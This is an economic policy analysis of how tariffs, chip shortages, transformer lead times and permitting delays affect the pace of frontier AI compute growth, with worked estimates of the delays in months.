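# Do tariffs, equipment shortages and permitting delays slow frontier AI, and does that help safety?

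## What are incidental frictions, and how could they slow AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. It takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems, which requires specialised chips, servers, electrical equipment and data centres. Governments tax this equipment, manufacturers run short of it, and local authorities can be slow to approve data centres, usually for reasons unrelated to any danger from AI.

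An incidental friction is a cost or delay that slows AI without being intended to, such as a general tariff, a shortage of electrical transformers, or a slow permit. These frictions interest people who worry about advanced AI because safety research takes time. A friction might provide some of that time without anyone having to negotiate for it, but it might also just let someone else take the lead.

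### Frictions, restraint and export controls

Incidental frictions differ from deliberate restraint in their purpose. A pause on training, or a legal cap on how much compute a developer may use, is deliberate because whoever imposes it wants AI to go slower. Such restraint can target the riskiest work and end when some safety condition holds. An incidental friction such as a customs duty falls as heavily on a server for weather forecasting as on one for a frontier training run, and it ends when trade policy changes, regardless of whether that condition holds.

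Export controls have a different aim, which is to slow a rival. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that while chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one fewer for American companies. On those terms, the controls succeed if they widen the gap between countries, and frontier AI may advance faster as a result.

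China's controls on mineral exports are a borderline case. Between August 2023 and September 2024, China introduced restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and many other industries use. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. Mining Technology, a trade publication, describes the ban as a response to new American restrictions on the chip sector. The ban looks like retaliation in a trade dispute, with any effect on AI a by-product.

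China's broader rare-earth rules of October 2025 are harder to call incidental. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025) cites national security and covers listed magnet and target materials made abroad if Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of their value. It also requires case-by-case review of exports used to make advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs compared that clause to American restrictions on China's chip industry, which seems fair. Because the notice names advanced chips and AI, it belongs with export controls, while the metals ban is closer to a tariff.

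China paused both measures in November 2025 and has since extended each pause by two months. The rare-earth rules are now paused until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the metals ban until 27 January 2027, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2026). The status of the older licensing rules for the metals is less clear. The White House announced their de facto removal, but the Chinese notice did not mention them, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* from CSIS, another Washington think tank. Even a paused ban can act as a mild friction, since a buyer who can count on only two months of supply has reason to stockpile.

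### From chip factory to released model

The supply chain begins in chip factories, called fabs. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data, and a packaging step joins the two. CNAS estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Three companies dominate memory. Shortages at this stage last because of long lead times, meaning the time from ordering or planning something to having it in use. A new fab takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). CNAS traces part of the 2026 shortage to ordinary commercial caution. Chipmakers had overbuilt after the pandemic and lost money, so TSMC and the big memory firms invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI demand took off. Like a tariff, this caution is clearly an incidental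 friction, since nobody meant it to slow AI.

Next, manufacturers mount the chips in servers with ordinary processors, more memory and networking gear, and ship them across borders, where tariffs can apply. If prices rise 10%, a buyer with a fixed budget gets about 9% fewer servers. Tariffs could also reduce the money available for AI. In April 2025, Axios' *Why tariffs are kryptonite to the AI business* predicted that a trade war would make investors cautious and weaken demand for AI products, and that small firms would suffer most because the largest companies had enough cash to withstand it. AI investment did not slump overall. By CNAS's count, five large technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure.

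AI chips go into use some time after they are sold. The research organisation Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 20 million H100-equivalents had gone to buyers by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if the lag between sale and use was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

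Servers need a building with power, and permits, grid connections and shortages of electrical equipment can delay both. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) says a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts gigawatt-scale sites, the largest kind, at about two years. One missing approval can threaten a whole project. In *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Liu (2026) describes a large data centre in New Mexico whose gas pipeline could not get a permit from local regulators. In September 2026 the cloud company Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice (a warning that outside events may prevent a contract from being carried out as agreed). Oracle will delay its payments if the site misses its 2028 opening.

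The last steps in the chain are the training run and the release. A run can occupy a large cluster for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Tariffs and permits affect this stage only indirectly, by reducing the number of chips or delaying their arrival. How soon a friction becomes noticeable therefore depends on where it enters the chain. A duty on servers can have an effect within a quarter or two, while the shortage from a fab that wasn't started in 2023 appears in 2026.

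### Training, experiments and serving customers

AI companies use compute to train models, to run experiments, and to run finished models for paying customers, which engineers call inference. The experiments test ideas at smaller scale, generate synthetic data and try out methods that may never ship.

Training is the best known of these, but it takes little of the money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending, or roughly 7% of all its compute spending that year. The research and development share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably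 account for a somewhat higher share of actual calculations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Three companies is also a small sample.

This gives a company short of compute some choice about what to give up. CNAS lists the options: tighter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models or a worse product. A developer that loses 10% of its compute could leave its next big training run untouched and make customers wait instead. That protects the next model but reduces revenue, and so the compute the developer can buy later. Cutting experiments also hurts the company later, because experiments contribute to algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute.

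### The binding constraint

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 servers but powered space for only 90, so it runs 90. If a tariff means it can afford chips for only 95 servers, it still runs 90. Power is the binding constraint here, meaning the input that currently limits output, and easing any other input would not increase output.

Microsoft was in roughly this position in late 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because it lacked finished buildings with electricity, TechRadar reported.

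The same logic applies to delays. Suppose a made-up site needs a permit (18 months), a transformer (24 months) and chips (12 months), and work on all three starts on the same day. The site opens after 24 months, not the 54 you get by adding them. Halving the permit time saves nothing, and a faster transformer saves at most six months, because the permit still takes 18. Delays add up only when one step has to wait for another, as when nobody will order the transformer until the permit arrives. Adding up every delay in the news will therefore overstate the total, perhaps by a lot.

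Sources disagree about whether chips or power is the main constraint now. CNAS argued in May 2026 that power had been the usual limit in 2024 and 2025 but that chip production had taken over, and it quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman: "Right now, again, it's chips." Liu wrote in November that power had replaced chips as the American bottleneck. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS was looking at the coming year or so, while the largest shortfall Liu cites is a Morgan Stanley projection for 2028. CNAS also notes that the main constraint varies with each company's contracts, and that the constraints affect each other, since a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

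The industry as a whole therefore has no single clear constraint, and most frictions limit only some parts of it. Where fab capacity is the limit, a tariff on servers barely changes how many chips the world produces, and mostly changes who pays for them or where they end up.

### From lost compute to lost months

Frictions come in different units: percentages for tariffs, gigawatts for power, months for permits. One formula converts a loss of compute into a delay. Let compute grow by a factor G each year, and let a friction remove a share s of it. What remains is 1−s of the old path, and it climbs back to the level the old path had reached once it has grown by a factor of 1/(1−s). At growth rate G that takes

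delay in months = 12 × ln(1/(1−s)) / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. For G, a reasonable value is 2.5, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Losing 10% of compute then costs 12 × 0.105 / 0.916, or about 1.4 months.

| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute grows 2× a year | 2.5× a year | 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
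| 10% | 1.8 months | 1.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months | 2.9 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 9.1 months | 6 months |

These delays are short, and they get shorter the faster compute grows. The last column roughly matches OpenAI's recent rate of growth. If a company growing that fast lost a fifth of its compute, it could recover to its planned level in under two months.

The formula can also convert a delay into a loss of compute. If a new holdup makes every delivery three months late, at G = 2.5 the world has about 20% less compute at any given moment than it would have had. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 give a similar result, with a one-quarter lag reducing 20 million H100-equivalents to 16 million.

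The figure of 2.5 describes new chips, not the installed stock, so a friction that removes 10% of new chips affects the stock gradually. With steady growth, the stock is about 6% smaller than it would otherwise have been after one year and 8% smaller after two. A friction slows AI relative to a forecast only if the forecast left it out. Permits were also slow in 2023, for example, so the trend already includes those delays.

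All of this concerns a level loss, a one-time cut in the amount of compute that leaves its later growth rate unchanged. A growth slowdown is a lasting fall in that rate, and it causes a delay that lengthens over time. Suppose compute had been multiplying by 2.5 each year and now multiplies by 2.0. On the old path it would have grown 15.6-fold in three years. At the lower rate that takes almost four, so the level due after three years arrives about a year late, and the level due after six years arrives nearly two years late. Compute falls 10% below the old path after just under six months, which matches the 10% level loss, and the delay keeps growing from there. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled AI capabilities instead of compute and also found that more distant milestones were delayed longer.

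The kind of loss a friction causes therefore matters a great deal. A tariff that is imposed once and then left unchanged causes a level loss, while a persistent limit on how fast fabs or power grids can expand causes a growth slowdown.

The formula gives the delay to compute as a whole, but a friction's effect on frontier AI also depends on who is delayed. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they can outbid other users for the remaining supply, a worldwide shortage may hardly slow them, and most of the delay will fall on those other users. A friction in only one country may slow the developers there but not their rivals elsewhere.

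## How much do tariffs raise the cost of AI computing?

Tariffs are the easiest incidental friction to quantify because governments publish the rates and record imports. At the end of 2025, American tariffs were probably delaying AI computing by two weeks at most. A duty on servers now under discussion in Washington could lengthen the delay to about two months. Exemptions account for nearly all of the difference.

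### Which tariffs have reached computers and chips

In April 2025 President Trump used IEEPA, an emergency-powers law, to put tariffs of 10% to 50% on goods from every trading partner. According to American Action Forum's *Tariff Exemptions*, this raised the effective tariff rate on all American imports from around 3% to roughly 14%. An effective tariff rate is the duties owed on a group of imports after exemptions, divided by the value of those imports.

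Chips were exempt from the tariffs from the start, and computers were exempted within days. Official guidance reprinted by the audio website ecoustics shows that a presidential memorandum of 11 April excluded a list of products, backdated to 5 April. The list included smartphones, network devices and all types of computers and their components, according to S&P Global's *Dialing down reciprocal duties on phones, computers, later increases a risk* (2025). Those goods had faced a 145% rate if they came from mainland China. The business news site Verdict valued the exempted imports at almost $390 billion a year, based on 2024 trade.

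The next measure works more like a fee on exports than a tax on AI chips. Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged 25% on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The tariff schedule defines the chips by two narrow bands of processing performance and memory bandwidth. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm's alert, concludes that the bands describe Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Foreign factories make both, and new export rules require any units bound for China to enter the United States first for testing. The duty is due when they enter, and it equals the 25% cut Trump had said he wanted from such sales.

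A separate heading in the tariff schedule exempts chips for use in American data centres from this duty. Chips for research, repairs, startups and several other American uses are also exempt. American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* estimates that the duty would cost $31 billion before exemptions and caps, but perhaps only about $4 billion a year after them. Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) reports, from customs data, that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid.

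In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, but the Section 232 duties survived because they rest on a different law. The administration replaced the IEEPA tariffs with a 10% surcharge, dated from 24 February to 24 July in the official schedule (*Annex I*, 2026). New duties were timed for the day the surcharge ran out (WTOP News, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, 2026). They add 10% to 12.5% to goods from 60 economies that, according to the White House, fail to keep out products of forced labour (Hsiao, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, 2026).

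Computers kept their exemption at least into the spring. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, says the February ruling left the coverage of AI goods largely unchanged. It is less certain how the forced-labour duties apply to these goods. In October 2026, CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, published a list of demands in which it asked the government to keep data centres out of two possible future tariffs but did not mention the forced-labour duties. This indirectly suggests that those duties were not adding much to the cost of servers.

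The first of the two is a second phase of the chip tariff. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported in August 2026 that the administration might scrap the data centre exemption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that a broad chip tariff is coming but companies committing to American manufacturing would escape it, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. If TSMC's Arizona factories count as such a commitment, many AI chips might still enter duty-free. If the second phase followed the model of the existing chip duty, importers would pay it on servers assembled in Mexico despite the country's free trade agreement with the United States. The official wording of the existing duty, reproduced by the logistics firm Gomsa (2026), adds it on top of any preferential rate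 under such an agreement. The new duty might be lower on goods from countries whose trade deals with Washington cap tariff rates.

The other possible tariff would come from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). On 25 November 2026, USTR (2026) determined that 14 economies had unreasonable policies relating to excess manufacturing capacity, a finding that allows it to impose duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act. The proposed maximum rates range from 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the European Union to 35% for Vietnam, with China at 20%, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reported that total duties on some Chinese goods would exceed 40%, including older duties. None of the proposed duties is in effect.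 Comments close on 5 January 2027 and hearings open on 25 January. USTR has made no finding yet on Mexico, which supplies about a quarter of America's AI-related imports.

For AI, the annexes matter more than the headline rates. Annex A of the Taiwan notice lists goods excluded from the tariffs, and *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, goes through them code by code. The list covers almost everything under the code for computers, including complete servers, processing units and storage. It also covers circuit boards, data switches and routers, and integrated circuits, with no limit on use. Computer power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are excluded only for use in civil aircraft. *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, gives the same account and adds that USTR is keeping an alternative plan with a 25% ceiling.

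The draft would therefore exempt a finished AI rack from duty but tax the power supplies and fans that an American factory needs to build the same rack, which is odd for a policy meant to bring manufacturing home. The exclusion also gives no protection against the second phase of the chip tariff. According to 羅, the notice separately leaves out goods that Section 232 already covers, including semiconductors, and the second phase would come under Section 232.

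### What AI goods actually pay

Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, has made the most careful estimate of the combined effect, in *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026). Customs codes describe products but not how buyers use them, so Waugh had a large language model read all 18,364 detailed import codes, cross-reference them with descriptions of American industries, and rate each code's relevance to AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. It rated 645 codes as high, including those for processors and for less obvious goods such as refined copper. Different prompts, and a cruder matching method with no language model, gave similar results.

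Under that classification, AI-related goods faced an effective tariff rate of 4.5% at the end of 2025, compared with 12.1% for non-AI goods. About 69% of AI-related imports by value were on at least one exemption list. If those goods faced no tariff, the remaining 31% must have faced an average rate of about 14.5%, slightly higher than the rate for non-AI goods. The low overall rate on AI-related goods was therefore due to the exemptions.

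If 80% of data-centre spending goes on imports taxed at 4.5%, costs rise by 3.6%. The 80% share is a high estimate, since builders also pay for land, labour and concrete. A buyer with a fixed budget then gets 3.5% less compute. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the conversion formula gives a delay of just under half a month, which is a rough upper limit. The recent tariffs account for less than this, because importers already owed some duty before 2025. The main weakness of the estimate is that customs codes don't separate goods bought for AI from other goods. A copper code, for example, covers wire for houses as well as for data centres. So 4.5% is the rate on goods that AI can use, and the rate on what AI companies bought could be a little higher or lower.

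Compute hardware makes up roughly half of these imports, according to an interview with Waugh in Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). The rest is electrical, networking and cooling equipment, which bears much of the duty. Section 232 tariffs of up to 50% apply to most steel, aluminium and copper and to many products containing them. A Section 301 action already imposes a 50% duty on Chinese chips, and another will add to it from 23 June 2027, at a rate USTR has yet to announce, according to EY (2025). New duties on polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, began on 4 December 2026. For most imported panels, they are 15% of the panel's value plus $0.38 per watt, and the per-watt charge alone comes to $380 million for a gigawatt of panels.

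These duties affect a fairly small part of data centre spending. Buildings, power and cooling make up about 22% of it, according to the figures CCIA uses. If tariffs raised all of those costs by 20%, total spending would rise by 4.4%, equivalent to a delay of a bit over half a month. A missing transformer can hold up a site for much longer than its price would suggest, but a tariff does not make the transformer arrive later.

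### What would ending the exemption cost?

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026) calculates that the 25% tariff amounts to an effective tax of 15.6% on every dollar of data centre investment. CCIA gets this figure by multiplying the tariff rate by computing equipment's share of data centre spending, which is 78% (61% servers, 10% networking and 6.5% storage), and by the share of that equipment that is imported, which is about 80% (the midpoint of a range from the World Trade Organization).

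With a fixed budget, a 15.6% rise in cost means 13.5% less capacity. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, this is a one-time loss equal to about 1.9 months of growth. The table shows the same calculation for other cases. The cost figures for the 10% and 25% duties come from CCIA. The last row is based on CSIS's 2025 paper *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, which claims that the 100% chip tariff Trump had just proposed could raise server costs by as much as 75%.

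| Case | Rise in data centre cost | Delay at 2.5× growth a year | Delay at 4× growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs at the end of 2025, upper limit | 3.6% | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 10% duty, servers exempt | 1.9% | 0.2 months | 0.2 months |
| 25% duty, servers exempt | 4.7% | 0.6 months | 0.4 months |
| 10% duty on chips and servers | 6.2% | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 25% duty on chips and servers | 15.6% | 1.9 months | 1.3 months |
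| 100% chip tariff, servers 75% dearer | 46% | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |

These are all level losses in new purchases, so the total stock of compute would fall behind more gradually.

CSIS also estimated the cost of the tariffs in force or proposed in 2025, and its figure agrees quite well with the first row. It expected them to add $75 billion to $100 billion over five years, which it equated to 15 to 20 fewer of the largest data centres. That is about 3% of the $3 trillion buildout in the paper's title, or less than half a month of delay.

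The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* objects that the 80% import share is an estimate rather than customs data, and that CCIA's members include the companies that would pay the tariff. Both points are fair, but the import share has little effect on the delay, which is 1.7 months at a 70% share and 2.1 months at 90%. CCIA's assumption that buyers would bear nearly the whole duty matters far more.

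### Is the $180 billion a year right?

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that tariffs put $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year, along with 474,000 jobs. This investment figure, published in October, is double the one in the June version, but the 15.6% has not changed. The June version put 20% of planned investment at risk. If CCIA kept that share, the estimate doubled because the base of planned investment grew from $2.25 trillion to $4.5 trillion, while the estimated harm per dollar stayed the same.

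The 20% is where the estimate is weakest. CCIA split the buildout into three groups and chose a share of each that the tariff would affect:

- 10% for the big technology companies that pay from their own cash (60% of the buildout)
- 40% for developers that borrow, and for specialist AI operators (30% of the buildout)
- 20% for everyone else (10% of the buildout)

The total is 6 + 12 + 2 = 20%. The ranking is plausible and CCIA gives reasons for it, but none of the three shares comes from data on how builders responded to past cost increases. Halving the 40% would cut the total to 14% and the annual loss to about $126 billion.

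"At risk" also covers projects that companies cancel, postpone beyond the period, or build in another country. All three might count as losses to the American economy, but a data centre that moves from Texas to Norway still runs the same chips, so the move doesn't reduce the world's computing capacity. If all the affected capacity were lost, a 20% loss would be equivalent to a delay of 2.9 months. If half of it moved abroad, the world would lose 10%, equivalent to 1.4 months.

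CCIA then counts each dollar of investment as a dollar of national output. It estimates that 65 cents of each dollar is American value added, including the profit that companies such as Nvidia make on chips manufactured in Taiwan, and multiplies this by 1.7 for knock-on spending. But Nvidia would keep much of that profit if it sold the same chips to a data centre abroad. The multiplier also assumes that workers and equipment from a cancelled project would sit idle, yet CCIA's October update says that the supply of critical inputs can't keep up with demand. In such a shortage, the next project in the queue takes the equipment, so much of the output isn't lost.

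*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, models a 25% tariff on all semiconductors and finds a cumulative output loss of $1.6 trillion over ten years. The average of $160 billion a year is close to CCIA's $180 billion, but the two are only loosely comparable because ITIF counts losses across the whole economy, while CCIA counts only data centres. ITIF's losses also build up slowly, starting at $170 per person, or a little under $60 billion nationally, in the first year. I would treat $180 billion as a high-end scenario for American investment, not as a forecast of lost computing power.

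### If the number of chips is fixed

The 1.9-month figure assumes that budgets stay the same and that buyers pay the whole duty. But budgets have been rising quickly. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend over $350 billion on AI data centres in 2025, by CSIS's count, and five large companies planned almost twice that for 2026. A company raising its spending that fast can probably find another 15.6%, so the duty would raise its costs but hardly delay it.

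Sellers might also absorb part of the duty. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in its 2025 financial year, so a chip it sold for $100 cost about $25 to produce. If Nvidia cut the price to $80, the buyer's total cost would still be $100 after a 25% duty, and Nvidia's margin would be almost 69%. CCIA doesn't expect sellers to absorb the duty, because the supply chain is so concentrated and buyers have no domestic alternative. Those conditions make the duty hard for buyers to avoid, but who ends up paying it also depends on whether sellers have other customers for the chips.

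Chip factories take years to build, so supply is close to fixed over a year or two. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the world has 100 chips, and American buyers have the money for 75 and foreign buyers for 25. If the United States adds a 25% duty and nobody changes their budget, the price before duty has to fall by 15% for all the chips to sell. American buyers then pay 6% more per chip, including the duty, and get about 71 chips, while foreign buyers get 29. The American loss is 6%, equivalent to about 0.8 months, and the world total stays at 100 chips.

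So a tariff imposed during a chip shortage mostly moves chips abroad, provided that buyers there have powered buildings to put them in. It reduces the total number of chips only later, because sellers, who receive 15% less per chip in the example, have less reason to expand. A tariff that discouraged new factories for years could slow the growth of computing instead of causing a one-time loss. Nobody seems to have estimated the size of this effect.

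In practice, when a seller rations chips among customers who would pay more, it doesn't need to cut its price. American buyers may pay the full tariff and still buy every chip they are offered. The tariff would then raise their costs without slowing AI.

### Uncertainty and borrowed money

Uncertainty about future tariff rules could make the delay longer than the simple calculation suggests. Federal courts cut down the tariff programme twice in 2026 (Almazora 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*), and the administration rebuilt it each time on a different legal basis. A builder who thinks a duty may soon disappear has a reason to wait. However, Newsroom America expects that the November proposals could lead importers to bring goods in early, which would speed up deliveries for a few months.

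I worry more about borrowed money. A hypothetical $10 billion data centre might be funded with $8 billion of debt and $2 billion from its owners. A 15.6% cost increase would add $1.56 billion. If the lenders won't lend more, the owners have to put in 78% more of their own money for the same building and the same rent. CCIA says developers of this kind typically project returns of 11% to 19% on their own money, and that the duty would use up roughly all of the cushion. It cites the March 2026 cancellation of 600 megawatts at the Abilene site of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, which happened under financial strain when no server tariff was in force.

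This matters for frontier AI because some leading developers rely on borrowed money and rented data centres, while Google can pay from its own profits. The same duty could delay one company by a few weeks and leave another without a site. According to CCIA's October update, the existing exemption covers only facilities above 100 megawatts, so a second phase that kept it unchanged would still tax servers in smaller data centres.

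### The slump that analysts expected in 2025

Many people expected the 2025 tariffs to do serious damage. In March, Fortune's *Trump loves AI but tariffs ramp up data center costs* (2025) reported worries about budget overruns and delays. It also cited a Bloomberg Intelligence projection that, if all planned projects went ahead, investment would rise by as much as 64% that year and 14% in 2026, before peaking at $135 billion in 2027. On 7 April an analyst told Fortune (2025) that companies would freeze projects until they could see the effect on costs, which could rise by up to 30% according to the article.

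By January 2026, imports of AI-related goods were 111% above their 2023 monthly average in dollar terms, while imports with little connection to AI had fallen 14%. Part of the AI increase reflects higher prices per machine. CCIA found that the number of processing units arriving from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times, though much of that rise must reflect more powerful machines. Either way, these figures are not consistent with a slump in AI investment.

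The forecasters were wrong about what happened, but the tariff they assumed never took effect, because the exemption for computers came four days after the article of 7 April. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, argues that the boom would have been impossible if technology companies had paid the tariffs that carmakers and homebuilders pay. I think that goes too far. By its own figures, imports of large computers and computer parts were about $302 billion a year. A 10% duty on them would have cost $30 billion, and the higher rates that applied to individual countries would have cost roughly $65 billion. Even if the four largest buyers had paid all of it out of their $350 billion, it would have delayed them by between one month and a little over two.

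Morgan Lewis' *The Impact of US Tariffs and Trade Policy on Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's note from that May, predicted more modestly that extra costs might not deter large firms chasing an AI breakthrough but could hold back those looking for cheaper alternatives. The prediction about large firms has held up well, but the other hasn't really been tested because of tariff exemptions. The administration exempted servers in April 2025 and American data centres in January 2026, and left servers out of the Taiwan draft in November. On that record, a full 25% duty on every AI server looks less likely than another tariff with large exemptions.

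## How long do equipment shortages hold up data centres?

Equipment shortages can delay a data centre for much longer than tariffs, which have so far added a couple of weeks. The delay at a given site ranges from nothing to more than two years, depending largely on when the developer ordered the equipment. The effect on the world's total AI computing also depends on which item is short. Chips waiting for a transformer sit unused or go to another site, whereas a shortage of chip factories means fewer chips are made. In late 2026, the shortage of chips is probably the tighter limit.

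The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, said in its November 2026 World Energy Outlook that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were among the limits on data centre growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The waits for these items differ a lot, as do the reasons for them.

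### Transformers and switchgear

A large power transformer lowers the very high voltage of a long-distance line to one a site can use. Switchgear routes the power and isolates faults. Manufacturers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Eaton and HD Hyundai Electric.

Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a consultancy's slide deck, puts the average American wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and about 143 weeks for generator step-up units, which connect power plants to the grid. A data centre that takes all its power from the grid doesn't need a generator step-up unit. Articles from 2026 often give the longer wait as 144 weeks and apply it to the largest transformers, but the deck sorts transformers by type, not size. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, also presents both figures as current.

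The 128-week average was 10 weeks shorter than in the previous quarter, but still far longer than the roughly 50 weeks that Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives for 2021. More recent figures mostly describe the worst cases. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. In July, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reported waits of three to five years for the biggest units and said some switchgear suppliers had almost nothing left to sell before 2029. The average wait for switchgear in the 2025 survey was only 44 weeks.

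Supply grows slowly, in part because manufacturers have to design, test and certify each large transformer individually. A finished transformer can weigh 400 tons, and the United States has only about 10 railcars that can carry the heaviest loads, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. Only one American mill makes the special steel used in transformer cores. Manufacturers also report shortages of copper wire and skilled workers.

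Low profits held back investment in transformer manufacturing for years. POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports that companies have committed nearly $2 billion to new North American capacity since 2023, a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on AI in a year. Siemens Energy and Eaton expect to open American plants in 2027, and Hitachi Energy a larger one by 2028.

Tariffs make this shortage somewhat worse. Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske point out in *Mind the gap* that tariffs make imports less competitive, so more buyers compete for American production slots. Tariffs can't slow a transformer that a factory is already building, and manufacturers avoid part of the steel duty by importing finished cores from Mexico and Canada. Wood Mackenzie's estimates of the added cost of a substation ranged from about 1% with only the metals tariffs to 8% with all the tariffs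 in force in August 2025. The effect on waiting times is harder to measure.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings, and he blames utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers. Tarver earns a 12% to 15% markup on these sales, and he counts from a later point than Wood Mackenzie, which counts from when the manufacturer receives the order. Still, his claim suggests that a flexible buyer might get a transformer much sooner than average.

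The outlook for grid equipment to 2030 depends heavily on demand. Because data on factory capacity are often private, Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, estimated how much American grid equipment manufacturers could make from the available metals. With high demand growth, the shortage reaches about 28.5% by 2030, and copper runs short first, from 2027. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports the study's estimate that transformers alone fall almost 15% short, or about 25% if a trade disruption cuts supplies of metal from unstable partners. With modest demand growth, there are enough transformers.

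AI developers may avoid much of the copper problem because the copper they need costs little relative to their budgets. In the study, data centre transformers contain about 280 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (roughly a gigawatt). At an assumed $12,000 a ton, that copper costs about $3.4 million, for a site that costs billions. Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the most. That would leave utilities short of transformers, which might then delay the data centres that depend on those utilities for power.

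### What a late transformer costs

Suppose a building takes 104 weeks to construct and its transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive. If the developer orders the transformer the day construction starts, the finished building waits 24 weeks for power. If the developer orders it 26 weeks earlier, it arrives two weeks before the building is finished and causes no delay. The delay is the transformer's lead time minus the construction time minus the head start, or zero if the result is negative.

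| Transformer's lead time | Delay if ordered on day one | Delay if ordered 26 weeks earlier | Delay if ordered 52 weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 weeks (Tarver's 14 months) | None | None | None |
| 128 weeks | 24 weeks | None | None |
| 144 weeks | 40 weeks | 14 weeks | None |
| 208 weeks (four years) | 104 weeks | 78 weeks | 52 weeks |

These figures leave out transport and installation. They also depend on how fast the building goes up. If construction takes 18 months, or 78 weeks, a transformer with a 128-week lead time ordered on day one arrives 50 weeks after the building is finished. Building faster than average therefore gains no time unless the developer also orders earlier.

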